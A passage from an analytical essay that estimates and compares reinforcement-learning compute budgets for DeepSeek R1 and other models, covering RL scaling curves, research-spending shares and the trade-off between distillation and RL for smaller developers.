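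R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the one in the supplement, or DeepSeek may have calculated the epochs from a different list. The mismatch affects the FLOP estimate only if the number of steps or the batch size is wrong. With 88,000 questions, 1.6 epochs would take only 4,400 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the change in answer length at step 8,200 and training curves that run to 10,000. The epoch figure or the dataset table is more likely to be wrong.

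### Later uses of the estimate

Erdil compared his FLOP estimate for R1 with V3's pretraining and got about 20%. That is five times the disclosed ratio in GPU-hours and about fifty times the likely ratio in FLOP. He said the estimate had many uncertainties, but The Decoder's article about his work left them out of its sentence that R1 "was reportedly trained with about 6e23 FLOP". That wording makes an outsider's estimate sound like something DeepSeek had announced.

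You was estimating how long companies could keep scaling up RL before it used as much compute as the largest training runs. He cited R1 as one of two models that had used more than 10²³ FLOP for RL, and concluded that reasoning models were probably not many factors of ten behind the largest runs. R1 now appears to have used far less than that. In his scenario, RL compute grows tenfold every three to five months, so starting fifty times lower would delay catching up by about five to eight months. The delay would be shorter in terms of spending, because the estimate was much closer in dollars. You was mainly interested in OpenAI's models, though, and OpenAI has not published their RL compute.

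Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) also used 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1 when discussing how many tasks future RL would need. It put R1's training data at roughly 600,000 maths problems, or six years of human work at five minutes per problem. The supplement lists only 26,000 maths questions for RL. The larger number may come from R1's SFT set, which contains about 600,000 reasoning samples.

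Epoch AI does not appear to have corrected its R1 estimate, but its researchers have changed the utilisation assumption behind the dollar figure. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining but only 5% to 20% for RL, because RL involves so much text generation. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%. Measured against the 16-bit peak speed they use for most models, R1-Zero's utilisation was about 3.5%, which is within the appendix's range but below the main text's.

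The assumed utilisation matters just as much when converting chip time to FLOP. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, recommends counting operations where possible and gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs. Applying that range to R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours would give 1.1 to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly nine to fourteen times the count from DeepSeek's settings.

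## What does R1 suggest about reinforcement learning budgets for open models?

R1's second stage took 5.3% as many GPU-hours as V3. This may be because RL needs little compute when developers start from a strong open base model, or because DeepSeek trained R1 before developers learned to use much compute for RL. GPU-hours for a final run also exclude the research behind it. Budgets from other developers help to judge how much each of these factors explains the low figure.

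### Budgets for comparable models

Nvidia disclosed the chip time for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model it built from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports the chip time for M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. *Olmo 3* gives enough detail to work out a figure for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives only a ratio for V3.2, which DeepSeek released in December 2025.

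Costs in the table assume $2 per GPU-hour, except for M1's, which is MiniMax's own total. Pretraining here includes later work on the base model, such as context extension. Blank cells mean the figure is unknown.

| Model | Stage covered | GPU-hours | Cost | Ratio to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R1-Zero, SFT data and R1 | 147K (H800) | $294K | 5.3% in GPU-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | RL for reasoning | 140K (H100) | $280K | under 1% in FLOP |
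| MiniMax-M1 | Full RL run | 258K (H800) | $535K | |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | RL | 113K to 140K (H100) | $226K to $280K | 11% to 13% in GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training | | | above 10%, unit not stated |

M1's hours are 512 chips multiplied by three weeks. Olmo's lower figure covers 21 days on 224 chips. The higher figure adds an earlier run of about five days, assuming it used the same number of chips.

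The GPU-hours used for reinforcement learning differ by little more than a factor of two, but their ratios to pretraining time range from under 1% to 13%. Most of that spread comes from how much computation went into pretraining the base models. Llama's pretraining took about twelve times as much as V3's, and Olmo's took about a third as much as V3's. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would have been 14% of the time spent pretraining Olmo's base model.

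The cost of an RL run depends on how many answers the model generates, how long they are, and how many parameters it uses for each token. It doesn't depend on how much text the base model was pretrained on, so "5% of pretraining" is a poor rule for setting a budget. The dollar range in the table, roughly $200,000 to $540,000 for a final run, is more useful.

These developers may not be typical, though, because a company that spent much more has less reason to publicize the amount. MiniMax put its figure of "just $534,700" in the abstract of its paper.

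The ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute is also uncertain for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, which gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, or about 0.4% of Llama's pretraining compute. If Nvidia's chips did only as much arithmetic per hour as R1-Zero's seem to have done, the ratio would be about 0.04%.

### Is RL cheap on an open base model?

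Llama-Nemotron Ultra is good evidence that an open model can reach R1's level with a small RL budget. According to Epoch AI, its benchmark scores were comparable to those of R1 and OpenAI's o1, and the compute for its RL stage would cost about $280,000 to rent. Before the RL, however, Nvidia fine-tuned the model on reasoning that R1 had generated. The model therefore benefited from some of the training DeepSeek had already paid for, so its RL budget isn't a reliable estimate of the cost of getting from a plain base model to R1's level.

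Before its RL began, MiniMax also trained its existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, with 70% of the mix from science, mathematics, code, books and reasoning. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters, so this took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 60% of the compute for V3's entire pretraining. At V3's efficiency, it would take 1.7 million GPU-hours, over six times as many as the RL run. MiniMax describes this extra pretraining as a foundation for the RL, so someone starting from an off-the-shelf base might need to do something similar.

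The clearest counterexample is Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly 25% of Composer 2's total compute. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much compute as the base model.

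That isn't all RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a large body of mostly code, a short round of SFT, and then large-scale RL, without giving the split in the account of those stages. But if RL took only a tenth of Cursor's share, it would still come to 30% of the base model's compute. (Cursor made the statement after users noticed that it had left Kimi out of its launch announcement, so it had a motive to stress its own contribution.)

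Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base model as Composer 2 and scaled up the training again. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model begins to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor keeps selecting and creating harder ones. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in GRPO when every answer in a group is correct. A large RL budget therefore has to cover new problems as well as chips.

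Other developers use very little compute for RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the released 40-step RL run, compared with about 35,000 for continued pretraining and 17,205 for SFT. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 4,000 GPU-hours for all post-training, or 1.7% of the 235,000 used for pretraining.

The EngGPT2 figures also provide a rare measurement of the efficiency gap between stages. Its developers counted 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in those 4,000 hours, which works out to about 8% of the peak speed of their A100 chips. The average for their training pipeline was around 21%. The figures don't separate RL from fine-tuning, but they are consistent with the estimates for R1-Zero.

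A strong open base model makes a useful RL run affordable, at a few hundred thousand dollars or less. That doesn't settle how much a developer should spend, and Cursor evidently found reasons to spend much more than DeepSeek had.

### DeepSeek's later budgets

DeepSeek itself went on to spend more. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, it names too little investment in post-training as one of three reasons why open models trailed closed ones, and puts its own post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If the denominator is V3's pretraining, the minimum is:

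10% × 2,664,000 = 266,400 GPU-hours, or about $533,000

That is 1.8 times R1's total and 2.6 times R1-Zero's. It is also close to what MiniMax spent on M1.

DeepSeek doesn't say which pretraining the 10% refers to. V3.2 started from V3.1-Terminus, a later version of V3, and DeepSeek continued pretraining it on another 946 billion tokens to adapt it to a form of attention that needs less compute. At V3's speed, those tokens would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, and including them would raise the minimum RL budget to about 283,000. Taking 10% of the continued pretraining alone would give only 17,000 GPU-hours. That is hard to believe, because it would cover about 1,700 steps at R1-Zero's average, and V3.2's last RL stage alone had thousands.

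The numerator is also imprecise, because DeepSeek applies the 10% figure to post-training in one place and to RL in another. The difference may be small, since RL probably made up most of the post-training.

DeepSeek spent much of this budget on models it never meant to release on their own. It used large-scale RL to train specialists from the same base model in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. These specialists then generated training data for the final model. Models trained on this data performed slightly worse than the specialists, and a further round of RL closed the gap. The RL also included about 85,000 agent tasks, which require the model to search the web, repair software or use other tools over many turns.

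DeepSeek reports that V3.2's performance kept improving as the RL budget grew, and expects a larger budget to improve it further. It doesn't publish a curve of performance against RL compute, and V3.2 also had new tasks and a modified algorithm, so the improvement can't be attributed to compute alone.

DeepSeek built the post-training of its next model, V4, around specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialists, each trained first by SFT and then by GRPO. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different limits on answer length. It then merged the specialists through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed RL stage used for V3.2.

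In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers, whereas in on-policy distillation the student generates the answers itself. For each token, the relevant teacher computes the probability of every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student detailed feedback on every token, while GRPO gives it a single score for the whole answer. DeepSeek used the teachers' full probability distributions because an approximation that needed fewer computing resources often made training unstable.

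This arrangement makes an RL budget harder to define. In the final merging stage, the model generates text as it would in RL but learns from teacher models instead of rewards. The RL itself takes place in specialist models that users never see. A fair count would have to include every specialist, just as R1's total includes R1-Zero.

DeepSeek's accounts of V4's pretraining and post-training don't include GPU-hours or the share used for RL. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times V3's. If DeepSeek still devoted 10% to post-training, the compute used for it would have roughly tripled.

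### How fast did RL grow elsewhere?

OpenAI increased its RL compute much faster. When it announced o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute. In the chart, the final version of o3 used about ten times as much compute as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little pretraining would be unlikely to score that high. The chart gives no absolute amounts, so o1 could have started well above or below R1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* cites a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

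R1-Zero's RL would have had to grow 26-fold to match V3's pretraining in GPU-hours. At OpenAI's pace of ten times every four months, that would take less than six months. Nearly a year after R1, DeepSeek claimed only that the figure for V3.2 was "above 10%" of pretraining. The true figure could be well over 10%, but nothing DeepSeek has published suggests that its RL grew as fast as OpenAI's.

Timing therefore explains well why budgets rose, but less well how fast they rose. R1's budget was low partly because the model came early, and DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was at least 80% larger than R1's if both are measured against the cost of V3. The much steeper growth was at closed companies, which haven't disclosed their starting budgets.

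### What does more RL buy?

The most direct evidence comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by researchers at Meta and several universities. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to study how performance changes with RL compute. In most experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection.

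They found that the results follow an S-shaped curve:

gain = (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a run gets 75% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times. Tripling the compute again would add less than seven percentage points.

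The researchers combined the best methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve they fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. A developer could use the same approach to decide whether to continue a run, and it is a better guide than another company's ratio of reinforcement learning cost to base model cost.

The ceiling varied with the method. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the RL update. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the fit is right, no amount of chip time would have got the less precise version past 52%. Other choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling.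 Some methods that looked better on small budgets ended up worse on large ones.

ScaleRL also reached a higher ceiling than a recipe based on DeepSeek's GRPO. This complicates the argument that DeepSeek should have trained R1 for longer, since its method might have run into diminishing returns. However, the 8-billion-parameter model's curve doesn't apply directly to R1, because the researchers found a substantially higher ceiling with a larger mixture-of-experts model, and V3 is larger still.

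Better methods can also reduce the cost of reinforcement learning. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, matched the performance of another algorithm, DAPO, in half as many training steps. The ScaleRL recipe uses CISPO's way of calculating updates.

### Final runs and research spending

All these figures are for final runs, or close to it. Denain and Wu estimated what share of a company's total spending on research compute went to final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had to disclose this total when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' FLOP counts, using a range of assumptions about utilisation and chip prices. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

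| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |

The shares are rough estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a range of 6% to 24%.

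M1's $534,700 RL run would be about 0.4% of MiniMax's research compute spending in the year covered. DeepSeek hasn't published an equivalent total. If its final runs took the same share of research compute spending as the three companies' final runs did, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply a total of $26 million to $61 million. R1's $294,000 would imply $1.3 million to $3.1 million, though a company-wide average is a weak basis for estimating the cost of a single stage of one model.

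These shares cover pretraining and post-training together, so they can't show whether RL needs more experiments than pretraining does. *Olmo 3* offers a little evidence on post-training. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which brought the total to about 37,000 GPU-hours instead of the roughly 9,200 for a single run. The first RL run then lost at least one of its five days to technical problems. A developer copying a published RL run will probably pay several times the cost of that run, unless it can copy the settings exactly.

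### Distillation or RL for smaller models?

A smaller developer may do better to avoid RL at first. In DeepSeek's comparison of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the model trained to imitate R1's samples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the model trained directly with RL.

The better result was also cheaper. The Olmo team's 32-billion-parameter model processes 1,960 tokens per second per H100 in pretraining. At that speed, three passes over R1's 4.3 billion tokens of SFT data would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, or $3,700, though long samples would slow this down somewhat. Adding the 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek lists for creating SFT data brings the total to just under $14,000.

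*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports direct RL runs on a model of the same size. Each run had 8,000 steps and took about 44 hours on 256 H100s, or about 11,300 GPU-hours, which comes to $22,500. DeepSeek's run had more steps and may have had longer answers, so it could have cost several times as much.

The comparison somewhat favors distillation. MiniMax found that CISPO beat GRPO on the same kind of Qwen base model, so a better RL algorithm would probably have raised the 47.0% score. Distillation also relies on a teacher that someone else trained, and the student's compute total excludes R1's 147,000 GPU-hours.

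RL can still improve a model after it has learned from examples of long reasoning. In the Olmo team's tests, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 70.3% on AIME 2024, while Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6%. Olmo was trained first on examples of long reasoning, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with RL. The two models have different bases and data, so RL doesn't account for the whole difference.

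The RL stage after distillation can be very short. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, was trained on the outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini and then given only 90 steps of RL. Epoch AI estimates that those steps generated about 460 million tokens and used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. For a developer with tens of thousands of dollars, it makes sense to distil from a strong open model first, then try a short RL run and extend it only while scores on held-out problems keep rising.
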